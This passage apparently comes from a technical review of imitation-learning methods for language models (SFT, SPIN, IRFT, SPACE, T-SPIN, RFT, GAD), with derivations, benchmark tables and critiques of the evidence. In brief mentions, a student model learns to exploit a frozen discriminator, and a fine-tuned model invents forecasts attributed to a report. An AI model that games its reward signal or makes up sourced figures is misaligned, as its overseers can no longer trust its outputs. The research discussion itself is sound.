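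If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which need little planning, and the online gain fell to about 1 point. With 6,000 test prompts, sampling error alone is about 0.6 points for each win rate. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, so a perfect judge would have to know the reference summary for each post. Online training then gave no improvement, although another epoch of offline DPO still helped slightly.

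Both results fit the explanation, but neither tests it strongly. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model without access to the reference summary will be a poor guide, so any theory that attributes the benefit to a good reward model predicts the same outcome. The constant gap across dataset sizes is weak evidence because the explanation implies that the gap vanishes with unlimited data, and Swamy and colleagues have to assume that their full dataset is still far from that point.

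### From preferences to demonstrations

The mathematics in Swamy and colleagues' paper applies directly to demonstrations. They remark that nothing in their argument is specific to preferences, and their theorem on SPIN is already about demonstrations. Their experiments do not apply as directly, because they compare two ways of using preference pairs and never test a contrastive method against SFT on the same demonstrations.

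A reward model trained on human preference pairs learns which responses people consider better, while one trained on pairs of a demonstration and a policy sample learns what distinguishes the two sources. This may be quality, but it may also be length or a habitual phrase. Such a distinction can be very easy to learn, but learning it is useful only if it reflects quality. The differences between demonstrations and samples also change as the policy improves, while the human preference pairs stay fixed.

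Swamy and colleagues argue that a reward built from token log-probabilities is as complex as the policy itself, because going from a simple reward to those log-probabilities means solving the whole generation problem. A method that uses log-ratio rewards, such as IRFT, therefore can't benefit from a generation–verification gap. If IRFT outperforms SFT, the cause must be something else, such as the log-sigmoid loss or stale negatives. A method that trains a separate reward model is more likely to benefit from the gap.

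### Rewards for individual tokens

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtained gains over SFT without using any negatives. They adapted inverse soft Q-learning, an IRL method that learns a Q-value for each possible next token, meaning the token's reward plus the value of the text position it leads to. The policy chooses tokens with probability proportional to exp(Q), so a language model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes probabilities, can serve as Q-values. The value v(s) of a prefix s is the log of the sum of exp(Q) over the vocabulary. For a demonstrated token a that turns the prefix s into s′, the loss is

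−log π(a | s) + λ (v(s) + log π(a | s) − γ v(s′))²

where γ discounts later values and λ sets the weight of the second term. At λ = 0, this is SFT. SFT takes no account of a constant added to all the logits at one position, since the probabilities stay the same. The squared term turns that constant into an estimate of value and asks each token's log-probability to match the change in value from one prefix to the next. The expression in brackets is the token's implicit reward, up to scale.

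After SFT, a PaLM 2 model scored 32.3 on English-to-German translation in BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. With seven non-zero values of λ, it scored between 33.7 and 35.7. T5 models also improved slightly on summarisation and more clearly on grade-school mathematics. The larger benefit was in diversity, which Wulfmeier and colleagues measured by how much a model's responses overlap with one another. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT was a poor substitute because higher settings sharply reduced accuracy.

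They also tried an online version, in which the policy's samples enter the squared term. With λ chosen by development-set score, BLEU was 34.6 without samples and 34.5 with them. On the mathematics task, samples again had little effect on accuracy but clearly increased diversity. For the smallest T5 model, generating a batch took 443 milliseconds, compared with 196 for the update.

Wulfmeier and colleagues explain the small effect on quality with a toy navigation problem in which 10% of moves go wrong. When the agent could return to its path after a mistake, online training raised its success rate by more than 11% over offline training. When it could not return, the difference was within the margin of error. A language model resembles the agent that cannot return, because it cannot delete a token it has written. This weakens the argument from distribution shift, since training on its own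 mistakes helps a model most when it can undo them.

Another token-level objective differs from standard SFT only in how much each position counts. Sun shows that matching the joint distribution of prefixes and next tokens leads to SFT with weight (K − k)/K on token k of a K-token response. Token 75 of 100 then counts about a quarter as much as the first token, where an error affects more of the response.

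Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, go in the opposite direction and look for a reward inside an ordinary SFT model. (They are a different group from the one that derived the minimax objective.) They show that SFT is the special case of inverse soft Q-learning with no discounting and no squared penalty. Over a response of H tokens, the objective sums Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1}), with V for the value of a prefix, and then subtracts V(s₀). Since Q − V is log π at each position, the sum is

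Σ log π(a_t | s_t) + V(s₀) − V(s_H)

The final value is zero and V(s₀) cancels, leaving the SFT objective. The logits of an SFT model therefore imply a reward for every token, log π(a_t | s_t) + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}). But SFT does not determine the constants in the logits, so the value terms are partly arbitrary. Dropping them does not change which policy is optimal, because they cancel over a complete response.

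Li, Vu and colleagues defined a reward as the log-probability under the SFT model minus the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT. They then used REINFORCE to train the SFT model further on the same prompts. Across four models and three benchmarks, GPT-4o preferred the result to the SFT model in 55% to 67% of comparisons. When they didn't subtract the checkpoint's log-probability, the win rate was below 50% in 11 of the 12 cases, partly because raw log-probabilities favour short responses. The useful signal seems to be in what changed during the second half of SFT, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy further in that direction. This requires samples from the policy, but it doesn't require assuming that they are worse than the demonstrations.

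### The case for the contrast

Li and colleagues, who derived the minimax objective, believe their methods learn to distinguish preferred from non-preferred responses mainly because they contrast demonstrations with samples. They argue that SFT never trains on bad responses, while their methods lower the likelihood of synthetic ones, which makes the methods more robust. The zero-mean identity refutes this for a linear loss with fresh samples, but they ran IRFT with a log-sigmoid loss and stale negatives. Defenders of the contrast can therefore accept both equivalence proofs and still argue that nobody uses the algorithm the proofs describe.

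In experiments by Li, Vu and colleagues, the baseline SPIN beat SFT in all 12 comparisons, with win rates between 51% and 59%. It did so with log-ratio rewards, where the generation–verification gap offers no help. But SPIN differs from SFT in its loss, negatives and amount of computation, so these wins do not show that the contrast was responsible. The reward-based method without assumed negatives had a higher win rate than SPIN in every comparison.

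Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the rewards more directly by measuring how well the implicit reward of a generated response correlated with its score on the task. For SFT models, the rank correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. For the online version of their method, they were 0.64 with one ROUGE measure on summaries, 0.43 with BLEU on translations and 0.17 with correctness in mathematics. They also found that the policy's samples were important for getting consistent correlations across tasks. ROUGE and BLEU measure similarity to a reference text, so the higher correlations may partly reflect resemblance to the demonstrations. The correlation was much weaker in mathematics, where the score depends only on the final answer.

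## Methods that use the model's own log-probabilities as the reward

The log-ratio reward scores responses with the language model's own log-probabilities, so it does not need a separate reward model, which would take up memory and require its own training. SPIN, IRFT and two later methods, SPACE and T-SPIN, build on this idea, although T-SPIN drops the reference policy.

### One round of training

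With the log-ratio reward, a round of training has four steps:

1. Sample one response y′ from the current policy for each prompt x in the demonstration dataset.
2. Pair y′ with the demonstration y, label y as the better response, and compute the log-probabilities of both under a frozen reference policy.
3. Take gradient steps on the policy to lower the log-sigmoid loss −log σ( β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − β log(π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)) ).
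4. After a set number of steps, return to the first step with the updated policy. Some methods also make a copy of this policy the new reference.

Suppose the reference policy gives the demonstration a log-probability of −120 and the sample −80. Such a difference is common, because a model tends to assign higher probability to its own text than to someone else's. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the two log-probabilities to −110 and −85, the log-ratios become 10 and −5. With β = 0.1, the demonstration's reward is then 1.5 higher than the sample's, and the loss falls to 0.20.

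This is the DPO loss, with the demonstration always in the place of the preferred response.

### SPIN as a game between two versions of a model

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) arrived at this procedure from self-play in board games rather than IRL. Their method, SPIN, is a game between two iterations of the same language model. The main player tries to tell demonstrations from generated responses, and the opponent tries to generate responses that the main player can't tell from demonstrations.

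The main player is a scoring function f. It minimises

E[ ℓ( f(x, y) − f(x, y′) ) ], with y from the expert and y′ from the previous policy π_t

where ℓ is any decreasing convex function. Chen and colleagues use the log-sigmoid loss. The opponent then looks for the policy that maximises

E[f(x, y′)] − β KL(π ‖ π_t), with y′ sampled from π

The solution is π_t reweighted by exp(f/β), where β is the parameter Chen and colleagues call λ. A network might not be able to represent that policy, so they allow only scores of the form β log(π_θ/π_t), where π_θ is a policy the network can represent. For such a score, the opponent's best policy is π_θ. Training the main player therefore also produces the next opponent, and the game reduces to minimising one loss per iteration. The reference is always the previous iteration's policy, so the penalty applies to the change in each iteration, not to the total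 distance from the starting model.

### When SPIN stops

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN can stay at the expert distribution once it reaches it, provided the network can represent that distribution. If π_t equals π_E, demonstrations and samples have the same distribution, so the average difference in their scores is zero for every candidate policy. Because the loss ℓ is convex, its average is at least its value at the average difference, so no policy can achieve a loss below ℓ(0). Keeping π_t achieves ℓ(0), so π_t is a global minimum for any β.

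The other half of the theorem is that if π_t differs from π_E, there is some β for which π_t is not a global minimum. One way to see this is to use π_E as the next policy. The average score difference is then β times the sum of KL(π_E‖π_t) and KL(π_t‖π_E), which is positive, so the loss falls below ℓ(0) for a small enough β.

The theorem identifies the resting point but does not show that the iterations reach it. A second theorem gives the exact minimum of the log-sigmoid loss in each iteration:

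π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · (π_E(y | x)/π_t(y | x))^(1/β)

Chen and colleagues take this to confirm that the process converges to the expert. The formula moves probability in the right direction, but the size of the move depends on β. When there are only two responses, each iteration multiplies the error in the policy's log-odds by 1 − 1/β. The error disappears in one step at β = 1, shrinks for any other β above 0.5, and grows for any β below 0.5.

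At β = 0.1, the value used in most of the experiments, the factor is −9. In the earlier two-response example, the first exact iteration overshoots to odds of 9¹⁰ to one, as with stale negatives, and the second moves the odds to 9⁸⁰ to one in favour of the other response. In practice, each iteration lasts only two epochs at a low learning rate, so the policy presumably stops far short of the exact minimum. SPIN at β = 0.1 therefore seems to depend on incomplete training. Chen and colleagues raised β to 5 for the last iteration and observed that a larger value makes training more stable near the target.

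### SPIN's benchmark scores

The experiments start from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had already fine-tuned for one epoch on Ultrachat200k. This dataset contains 200,000 dialogues generated with OpenAI models, so the "expert" is another language model. Chen and colleagues sampled responses to 50,000 prompts from this dataset. From the second iteration on, they trained on both the new samples and those from the previous iteration.

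The average in the table covers six benchmarks, including GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), TruthfulQA (resistance to common falsehoods) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects).

| | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, first iteration | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
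| SPIN, second iteration | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, third iteration | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, fourth iteration | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| DPO on 62,000 preference pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for 78% of the total gain, while MMLU falls slightly. On MT-Bench, which rates open-ended answers, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over three iterations. SPIN used no preference data, yet in the second iteration it overtook the DPO model, which started from the same checkpoint and used preferences from GPT-4. The tables give one value per setting, with no error bars.

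The extra epoch of SFT shows that repeating SFT was not enough here, but not which part of SPIN helped. Chen and colleagues also trained for more epochs on the first iteration's samples. The score levelled off below the second iteration's, and they conclude that iterating is necessary. But a new iteration replaces both the samples and the reference policy, so either change could explain the higher score.

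Their examples suggest that the model learns the style of the demonstrations quickly but their accuracy less reliably. One prompt asks how the economy of Horsham, an English town, compares with its neighbours. The demonstration says it has no access to current data and suggests where to look. After one iteration, the model's answer also begins with this disclaimer. After three, it still does, but then gives precise growth forecasts and attributes them to a 2019 report.

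### IRFT and more frequent sampling

IRFT uses the same loss but lets the user set the sampling schedule by choosing the number of rounds, T, and the number of gradient steps per round, K. Li and colleagues point out that SPIN's first iteration is IRFT with T = 1 and all the gradient steps in that one round. They count SPIN's second iteration as T = 2, but this is exact only if the reference policy is also replaced between rounds, and their version of IRFT keeps it fixed.

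Larger values of T divide the run into shorter rounds. With T = 5 and two epochs in total, the model generates samples for about a fifth of the data at a time, so the negatives come from a more recent version of the model for the same total number of samples. The fairest comparison is between runs with the same number of epochs. The scores are averages over the six benchmarks.

| Rounds of sampling (T) | Total epochs | zephyr-7b | pythia-1.4b |
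|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 59.48 | 37.27 |
| SFT | 2 | not reported | 37.27 |
| 1 (SPIN, first iteration) | 2 | 60.32 | 37.35 |
| 5 | 2 | 60.71 | 37.36 |
| 8 | 2 | 59.85 | 37.43 |
| 2 (SPIN, second iteration) | 4 | 61.02 | 37.18 |
| 10 | 4 | 61.03 | 37.69 |
| 16 | 4 | 60.25 | 37.57 |

Li and colleagues conclude that IRFT outperforms SPIN because it samples more often, and they recommend T = 5. The zephyr-7b results hardly support this. With two epochs, five rounds beat SPIN by 0.39 points, but eight rounds trail it by 0.47. With four epochs, ten rounds lead by 0.01 and sixteen trail by 0.77. Li and colleagues suggest that very frequent sampling adds variance. This might explain the weaker results at eight and sixteen rounds, but their tables include no repeated seeds or error bars to test it. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so a score near 34% has a standard error of about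 1.3 points before counting variation between training runs.

The pythia-1.4b results all fall within half a point of each other, and the model solves between 1% and 3% of the GSM8K problems in every setting. The printed average for T = 16 is 37.57, but the six printed scores average 38.02, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong. If the average is wrong, T = 16 gives the best pythia result, 0.75 points above the starting model.

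Li and colleagues also trained zephyr-7b with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The model averaged 59.86 with SFT, 60.13 with SPIN and 60.87 with IRFT at T = 5. SPIN beat SFT by only 0.27 points. Further SFT raised the average slightly, whereas it lowered the average in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

The gain from SPIN's first iteration was also much smaller than in the original paper, 0.84 points against 2.66. Li and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, that Chen and colleagues used an early version of zephyr-7b-sft-full, released before its training was complete. Under the same evaluation software, the early version scored 26.23 on GSM8K and the later one 34.19. Part of SPIN's large gain on GSM8K may therefore have been achievable with SFT alone. The averages in the two papers aren't directly comparable, because they use different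 variants of some benchmark scores.

### The vanishing gap

Two papers with overlapping authors, *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), argue that SPIN becomes unstable because its loss depends only on the gap between two rewards. If a sample is identical to the demonstration, the gap is zero for every policy, so the loss for that pair is always log 2 and its gradient is zero. As the samples approach the demonstrations, the loss tends to a constant, every policy becomes optimal, and training can drift.

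The argument is correct for identical responses, which are likely when a prompt has a one-word answer. It is weaker for long responses, because two samples from the same distribution are rarely identical. In the example with two responses, suppose the policy has reached the expert's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The demonstration and the sample are then identical in 82% of pairs, and these pairs contribute nothing. The other 18% are split evenly between the two possible orders, so changing the policy in either direction raises the loss, and the expert distribution is still the unique minimum.

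The objective would be constant in this case with a linear loss, or in the form that Wang, Chen and colleagues give for SPIN, which is a difference between two losses. Chen and colleagues instead apply one loss to the difference. The finite dataset is a more likely cause of trouble near the expert, because a large network can lower the loss by memorising which texts are demonstrations, even when demonstrations and samples differ only by chance.

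The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so training can widen this gap while making both responses less likely. Wang, Chen and colleagues observed this in SPIN's first iteration. The demonstrations' reward fell more slowly than the samples', so the gap grew throughout even as the model became less likely to produce the responses it was supposed to imitate. A vanishing gap therefore cannot explain this decline.

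### SPACE: scoring each response separately

SPACE replaces the comparison with two classification problems. The model has to label each demonstration as real and each sample as generated, using a reward with no coefficient in front, r(y) = log(π(y | x)/π_t(y | x)). With equal numbers of demonstrations and samples, the loss is

−E[ log σ(r(y)) + log σ(−r(y′)) ]

This is noise-contrastive estimation, with the previous policy as the noise distribution. With μ samples per demonstration, a randomly chosen response is μ times as likely to be a sample as a demonstration, and the loss adjusts for this.

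Unlike SPIN, SPACE can assign different losses to pairs with the same reward gap. Suppose the demonstration and the sample have rewards of −1 and −3 in one pair, and 1 and −1 in another. The gap is 2 in both, so with β = 1 SPIN's loss is 0.13 for each. The SPACE loss is 1.36 for the first pair and 0.63 for the second, because the demonstration's reward is negative in the first. If the two responses are identical, the SPACE loss is lowest when their reward is zero, so the pair helps keep the policy where it is, whereas it has no effect in SPIN.

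Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that the minimum of this loss is the expert distribution, whatever the previous policy was. The gradient makes this plausible. With one sample per demonstration, the step that lowers the loss is

Σ [π_t(y)/(π(y) + π_t(y))] · (π_E(y) − π(y)) ∇ log π(y)

and it vanishes when π equals π_E. (The paper prints π_t in place of π inside the second bracket, which is correct only for the first step of an iteration.) They also prove that a policy that has reached the expert distribution stays there, and present this as an advantage over SPIN. But SPIN with the log-sigmoid loss has the same property when data are unlimited. A clearer theoretical difference is that SPACE aims at the expert distribution in every iteration, while SPIN does so only at β = 1 and aims far beyond it at β = 0.1.

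In the main experiment, they trained Mistral-7B on 50,000 demonstrations from Ultrachat200k. The averages cover ten benchmarks.

| | SPIN, average | SPACE, average | SPIN, GSM8K | SPACE, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.42 | 48.42 | 37.68 | 37.68 |
| First iteration | 48.51 | 50.18 | 38.29 | 41.32 |
| Second iteration | 47.82 | 51.48 | 32.85 | 45.41 |
| Third iteration | 49.33 | 51.83 | 40.26 | 45.55 |
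| Fourth iteration | 48.61 | 52.03 | 34.87 | 45.84 |
| Fifth iteration | 48.57 | 52.43 | 34.70 | 46.02 |

SPACE improved in every iteration and finished almost 4 points ahead of SPIN. Its score rose most on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 23.63 to 35.90. These are again single values, but SPACE's lead over SPIN is much larger than the differences between SPIN and IRFT.

The results are weaker evidence for the vanishing gap. SPIN's average fell in the second iteration and recovered in the third, while the theory predicts trouble only once the samples have become good. In the original SPIN paper, the average rose in all four iterations. Wang, Chen and colleagues started this experiment from a pretrained model, whereas SPIN was designed to run after SFT. SPACE also changes the coefficient on the log-ratio as well as the form of the loss. If SPIN ran at its usual β of 0.1,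 the coefficient could explain part of the difference.

Two iterations of SPACE on 50,000 demonstrations also gave a higher average score than SFT on 100,000 demonstrations, on the full 200,000, or on the full 200,000 with every example duplicated. Each SPACE iteration has two epochs and uses two responses per prompt, so two iterations process 400,000 responses. The largest SFT run processed at least as many, so SPACE's advantage did not come from longer training.

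### T-SPIN: adding the initial model's responses

T-SPIN keeps the gap but adds a second one that should not vanish. For each prompt, it takes the demonstration y, a sample y′ from the previous policy and a sample y₀ from the initial policy, and trains the model to score y above y′ and y′ above y₀. As long as the policy has improved since the start, the second comparison still gives a gradient when y and y′ have become indistinguishable.

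The other change is to remove the reference policy. Wang, Sun and colleagues object that SPIN trains on log-ratios, while generation depends on log-probabilities alone. In the earlier numerical example, training raised the demonstration from −120 to −110 and lowered the sample from −80 to −85. The demonstration then has the higher reward, but the model is still e²⁵ times more likely to generate the sample. Wang, Sun and colleagues found the same mismatch in SPIN's training runs. They therefore replace the opponent's KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight α, which makes the reward α log π(y | x). The full loss is

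ℓ( α log π(y | x) − α log π(y′ | x) ) + w · ℓ( α log π(y′ | x) − α log π(y₀ | x) )

where w sets the weight of the second comparison. (The paper calls this weight β.)

According to Wang, Sun and colleagues, T-SPIN keeps the demonstrations' log-probabilities above those of the samples throughout training and is more stable than SPIN. They report that T-SPIN trained on 50,000 demonstrations performs about as well as SFT on the full 200,000, and better on some tasks.

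Removing the reference policy causes two problems, one of which is that the loss becomes more sensitive to length. Suppose a demonstration has 200 tokens, a sample has 100, and every token has probability 0.5. Their log-probabilities are −139 and −69, so the demonstration scores far below the sample in the loss, although their per-token probabilities are equal. If the demonstration were the shorter one, it would score far above the sample. Subtracting the reference policy's log-probability for each response removes most of this effect.

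The other drawback is that training no longer generally stays at the expert distribution once it gets there. In the two-response example with a uniform initial policy and α = w = 1, exact minimisation moves the policy from the expert's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.79 and 0.21 in one iteration, and later iterations settle at 0.75 and 0.25. Some combinations of α and w would keep the policy at 0.9, but finding them requires knowing the expert's probabilities.

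### Memory and compute compared with SFT

Li and colleagues estimate that IRFT has the same peak memory as SFT and takes as long as SFT plus the time to generate the samples. Their other algorithm, RFT, also has to hold a reward model in memory and takes about as long as two SFT runs plus generation.

The estimate for IRFT is somewhat optimistic. The loss needs the reference policy's log-probabilities, which means either keeping a second copy of the model in memory or computing two log-probabilities per pair before each round. There are also two responses to train on per prompt, compared with one in SFT. Chen and colleagues describe SPIN as needing the same training computation as SFT, but this can only be true per response. For the same prompts and epochs, SPIN needs about twice as much.

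On eight A100 GPUs, generating 50,000 samples for SPIN took 1.45 hours. Training took 4.32 hours in the first iteration and 8.64 hours in each later one, because the dataset had doubled. All four iterations took about 36 hours. Training took most of that time, so faster generation would reduce the total only modestly.

With one sample per demonstration, each SPACE iteration took 0.83 hours for generation and 3.20 hours for training on eight H100 GPUs. With seven samples, an iteration took 18.4 hours. The extra samples raised the average from 50.18 to 51.06 in the first iteration, but the advantage was gone by the third (51.83 with one sample and 51.75 with seven). T-SPIN needs no reference policy during training, but it trains on three responses per prompt. The initial model's responses add little generation time because they stay the same in every iteration.

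## Methods that train a separate reward model against the policy

A separate reward model needs more memory and computation than the log-ratio reward, but it can be a simpler function than the policy. When it is simpler, Swamy and colleagues' generation–verification gap predicts a benefit. The methods in this section differ mainly in how often they update the reward model and what information they give it.

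### The training loop and GRPO

A typical training step has three parts:

1. Draw prompts with their demonstrations, and sample N responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Pair each of the N responses with the demonstration for the same prompt, and update the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss so that it scores the demonstration higher.
3. Score the N responses with the reward model, and make the policy more likely to produce those that scored above the group's average.

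For the third part, most recent methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. PPO usually trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO compares each response with the others in its group. If the responses have rewards r₁ to r_N, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_N)) / std(r₁, …, r_N)

Four responses with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. GRPO then updates the policy in the direction of the average of Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x). It also limits the size of each update, as PPO does, and usually includes a KL penalty towards the reference policy. The demonstration is not in the group, so it influences the policy only through the reward model.

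Subtracting the mean removes any constant that the reward model adds to all its scores for a prompt, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same weight, so rewards between 0 and 0.01 move the policy as strongly as rewards between 0 and 10.

### What an ideal reward model learns

Suppose the reward model can represent any function and has unlimited data. For a single prompt, let q be the distribution of the negatives, and assume that π_E and q both give every response a positive probability. Take two different responses a and b, and write d for r(a) − r(b). The two meet in training with a as the demonstration with probability π_E(a) q(b), and with b as the demonstration with probability π_E(b) q(a). Together, these cases contribute

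−π_E(a) q(b) log σ(d) − π_E(b) q(a) log σ(−d)

to the Bradley–Terry loss. This expression is convex in d, and its derivative is zero when

d = log(π_E(a)/q(a)) − log(π_E(b)/q(b))

The score log(π_E(y)/q(y)) has the right difference for every pair of responses at once, so it minimises the whole loss. (A pair of identical responses contributes log 2 whatever the scores are.) Since the loss fixes all the differences, the only freedom left is a constant:

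r*(y) = log(π_E(y)/q(y)) + c

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) states this result as a theorem and illustrates it with two kinds of response, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the student gives it 20% of the time. With fresh negatives, the ideal reward for A is higher than the reward for B by log 16, or 2.77. When the student gives A 60% of the time, the difference falls to 0.98, and at 80% it is zero. Once the student matches the teacher, every response has the same reward, so the reward model provides no further training signal.

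Apart from the constant, the policy's average reward with fresh negatives is E[log(π_E/π)] = −KL(π ‖ π_E). A policy-gradient step treats the reward as fixed, but this does not change the gradient, because the term it ignores is the average of ∇ log π over the policy's samples, which is zero. Without a KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation, the ideal loop therefore performs gradient descent on KL(π ‖ π_E), the mode-seeking divergence. The reward model supplies the ratio π_E/π, which demonstrations alone do not provide.

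In practice, the reward model is never ideal, and its errors matter more near the end of training because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the responses in a group are A and half are B, their advantages are +1 and −1 whether their rewards differ by 2.77 or 0.01. When the policy is close to the expert, the true differences are small, and a slight error in the reward model can push the policy away from the expert as strongly as a large error would.

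### Training the reward model only once

In theory, RFT, the version of the minimax algorithm with an explicit reward model, alternates between training the reward model and training the policy. In their experiment, Li and colleagues ran a single round, training the reward model on the whole dataset before training the policy, so all the reward model's negatives came from the starting policy. If the reward model learned the ideal Bradley–Terry score, its reward was log(π_E/π_ref). The optimal policy under the KL penalty was then the target of SPIN's first iteration, which overshoots the expert when β is below 1. A second round would train the reward model on the overshooting policy's responses, which could correct the reward.

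The policy was pythia-1.4b and the reward model was pythia-1b. Li and colleagues began with SFT on about 160,000 preferred responses from Anthropic-HH, a dataset in which people compared pairs of dialogue responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used beaver-7b-v3.0-reward, a public reward model for the same two qualities, to select the 10,000 highest-scoring responses. They continued training on these demonstrations with either RFT or more SFT, and used the same beaver model to score the resulting models' responses to test prompts. The RFT model scored higher than both the starting model and the one with extra SFT.

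SFT and RFT had the same 10,000 demonstrations, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the learned reward was trained to separate the responses beaver scored highest from ordinary ones, and reinforcement learning then maximised that reward. A higher beaver score shows that RFT learned more from the data about which responses beaver scores highly than SFT did. It doesn't establish that people would also prefer RFT's responses, which a second reward model or human raters could have tested.

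### Training the reward model throughout

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, update the reward model, a discriminator, at every step. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains a smaller student on the text of a teacher whose token probabilities are unavailable, as is usual for commercial models. When they froze the discriminator instead, the student soon learned to exploit it.

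The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an added layer that turns the final token's internal representation into a score. During a warm-up epoch, the student does SFT on the teacher's responses while the discriminator learns to distinguish them from the student's. The full loop then runs for two epochs, with eight responses per prompt.

The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The students were five instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The baseline was three epochs of SFT on the teacher's responses. GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt and rated it alongside the student's. The scores appear to be the student's share of the two ratings combined, so 50 would mean parity with GPT-4o. The table gives scores on 500 held-out LMSYS prompts, with average response lengths in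 tokens.

| Student | Before training | SFT | GAD | Length, SFT | Length, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat SFT for every student, and did so again on three other sets of prompts, where SFT often did not improve on the original Qwen models. When Ye and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher for the two Llama students, GAD still won seven of eight comparisons with SFT.

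Differences in response length make the LMSYS results harder to interpret. The teacher's responses averaged 329 tokens, and SFT reproduced that length closely, while GAD's responses were 13% to 33% longer. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, which could favour longer answers. The Qwen students, whose responses grew most relative to SFT, also gained most in score (1.4 to 1.6 points, against 0.5 and 0.6 for the Llama students). The 14B student scored slightly above its teacher's 51.7, which one would not expect from imitation alone.

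Ye and colleagues attribute the longer responses to on-policy sampling, which lets the student keep its original length distribution. This explanation fits the results on the other three prompt sets, but on LMSYS every GAD student wrote longer responses than it had before training. An ideal discriminator would have penalised the students' responses for being longer than the teacher's.

Longer answers can't explain all of GAD's gains, because the 7B student improved on its original scores at nearly the same length. On the Vicuna prompts, its score rose from 49.1 to 51.4 while its average response grew from 502 tokens to 512. On the Dolly prompts, its score rose from 47.6 to 48.5 with about five extra tokens. GAD's lead over SFT may still be partly an effect of longer answers.

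Human annotators compared GAD with the original model and with SFT for three of the students. In almost all of these comparisons, GAD won more than half of the time and lost less than 30%. These results support GAD without relying on GPT-4o as the judge, but human raters can favour longer answers too. Ye and colleagues also chose each run's checkpoint by its GPT-4o score, after excluding checkpoints whose responses were of unacceptable length. If the scores fluctuate more during adversarial training than during SFT, picking the best checkpoint helps GAD more than SFT.

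The 14B student trained with SFT shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, yet it scored lower, which also agrees with the theory. In a toy experiment, a student limited to a single bell curve learned from a teacher with several peaks. SFT spread the student's probability over all the peaks, while the adversarial method concentrated it on the peaks the student could fit, as minimising KL(π ‖ π_E) should.

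### What GAD depends on

Ye and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. The last column is the average over the three other sets of prompts.

| | LMSYS | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 7B student, SFT | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 7B student, GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| … without warming up the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| … without warming up the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| … with a 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
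| 3B student, SFT | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| 3B student, GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| … with a cross-entropy loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| … with a 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |

Skipping the discriminator's warm-up made the student slightly worse than SFT alone. Skipping the student's warm-up did less harm. Ye and colleagues explain that without this warm-up, the student's responses are so different from the teacher's that the discriminator separates them easily. In terms of the density ratio, the two distributions barely overlap, so the discriminator can classify responses almost perfectly from a superficial feature that appears in all the teacher's responses. Training then puts little pressure on the discriminator to learn which of the student's responses are better than others.

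The effect of the loss is harder to explain. With the cross-entropy loss, the discriminator labels each response separately as coming from the teacher or the student. Its ideal score is also log(π_E/π), up to a constant that GRPO removes. The choice of loss would therefore make no difference with an ideal discriminator, so the 1-point drop must come from how the discriminator learns from limited data. One possible reason is that comparing two responses to the same prompt removes anything the prompt contributes to the score, while classifying them separately does not.

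A larger discriminator didn't help, which agrees with Swamy and colleagues' finding that larger reward models bring no visible gain. Their explanation also implies that a discriminator smaller than the student might be good enough, which would save computation, but the ablation didn't test this. None of these scores have error bars, so the smallest differences could be noise.

The 14B run took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. SFT and GAD trained for the same number of epochs, but GAD also generated eight responses per prompt and trained a second network on them, so the comparison does not control for compute.

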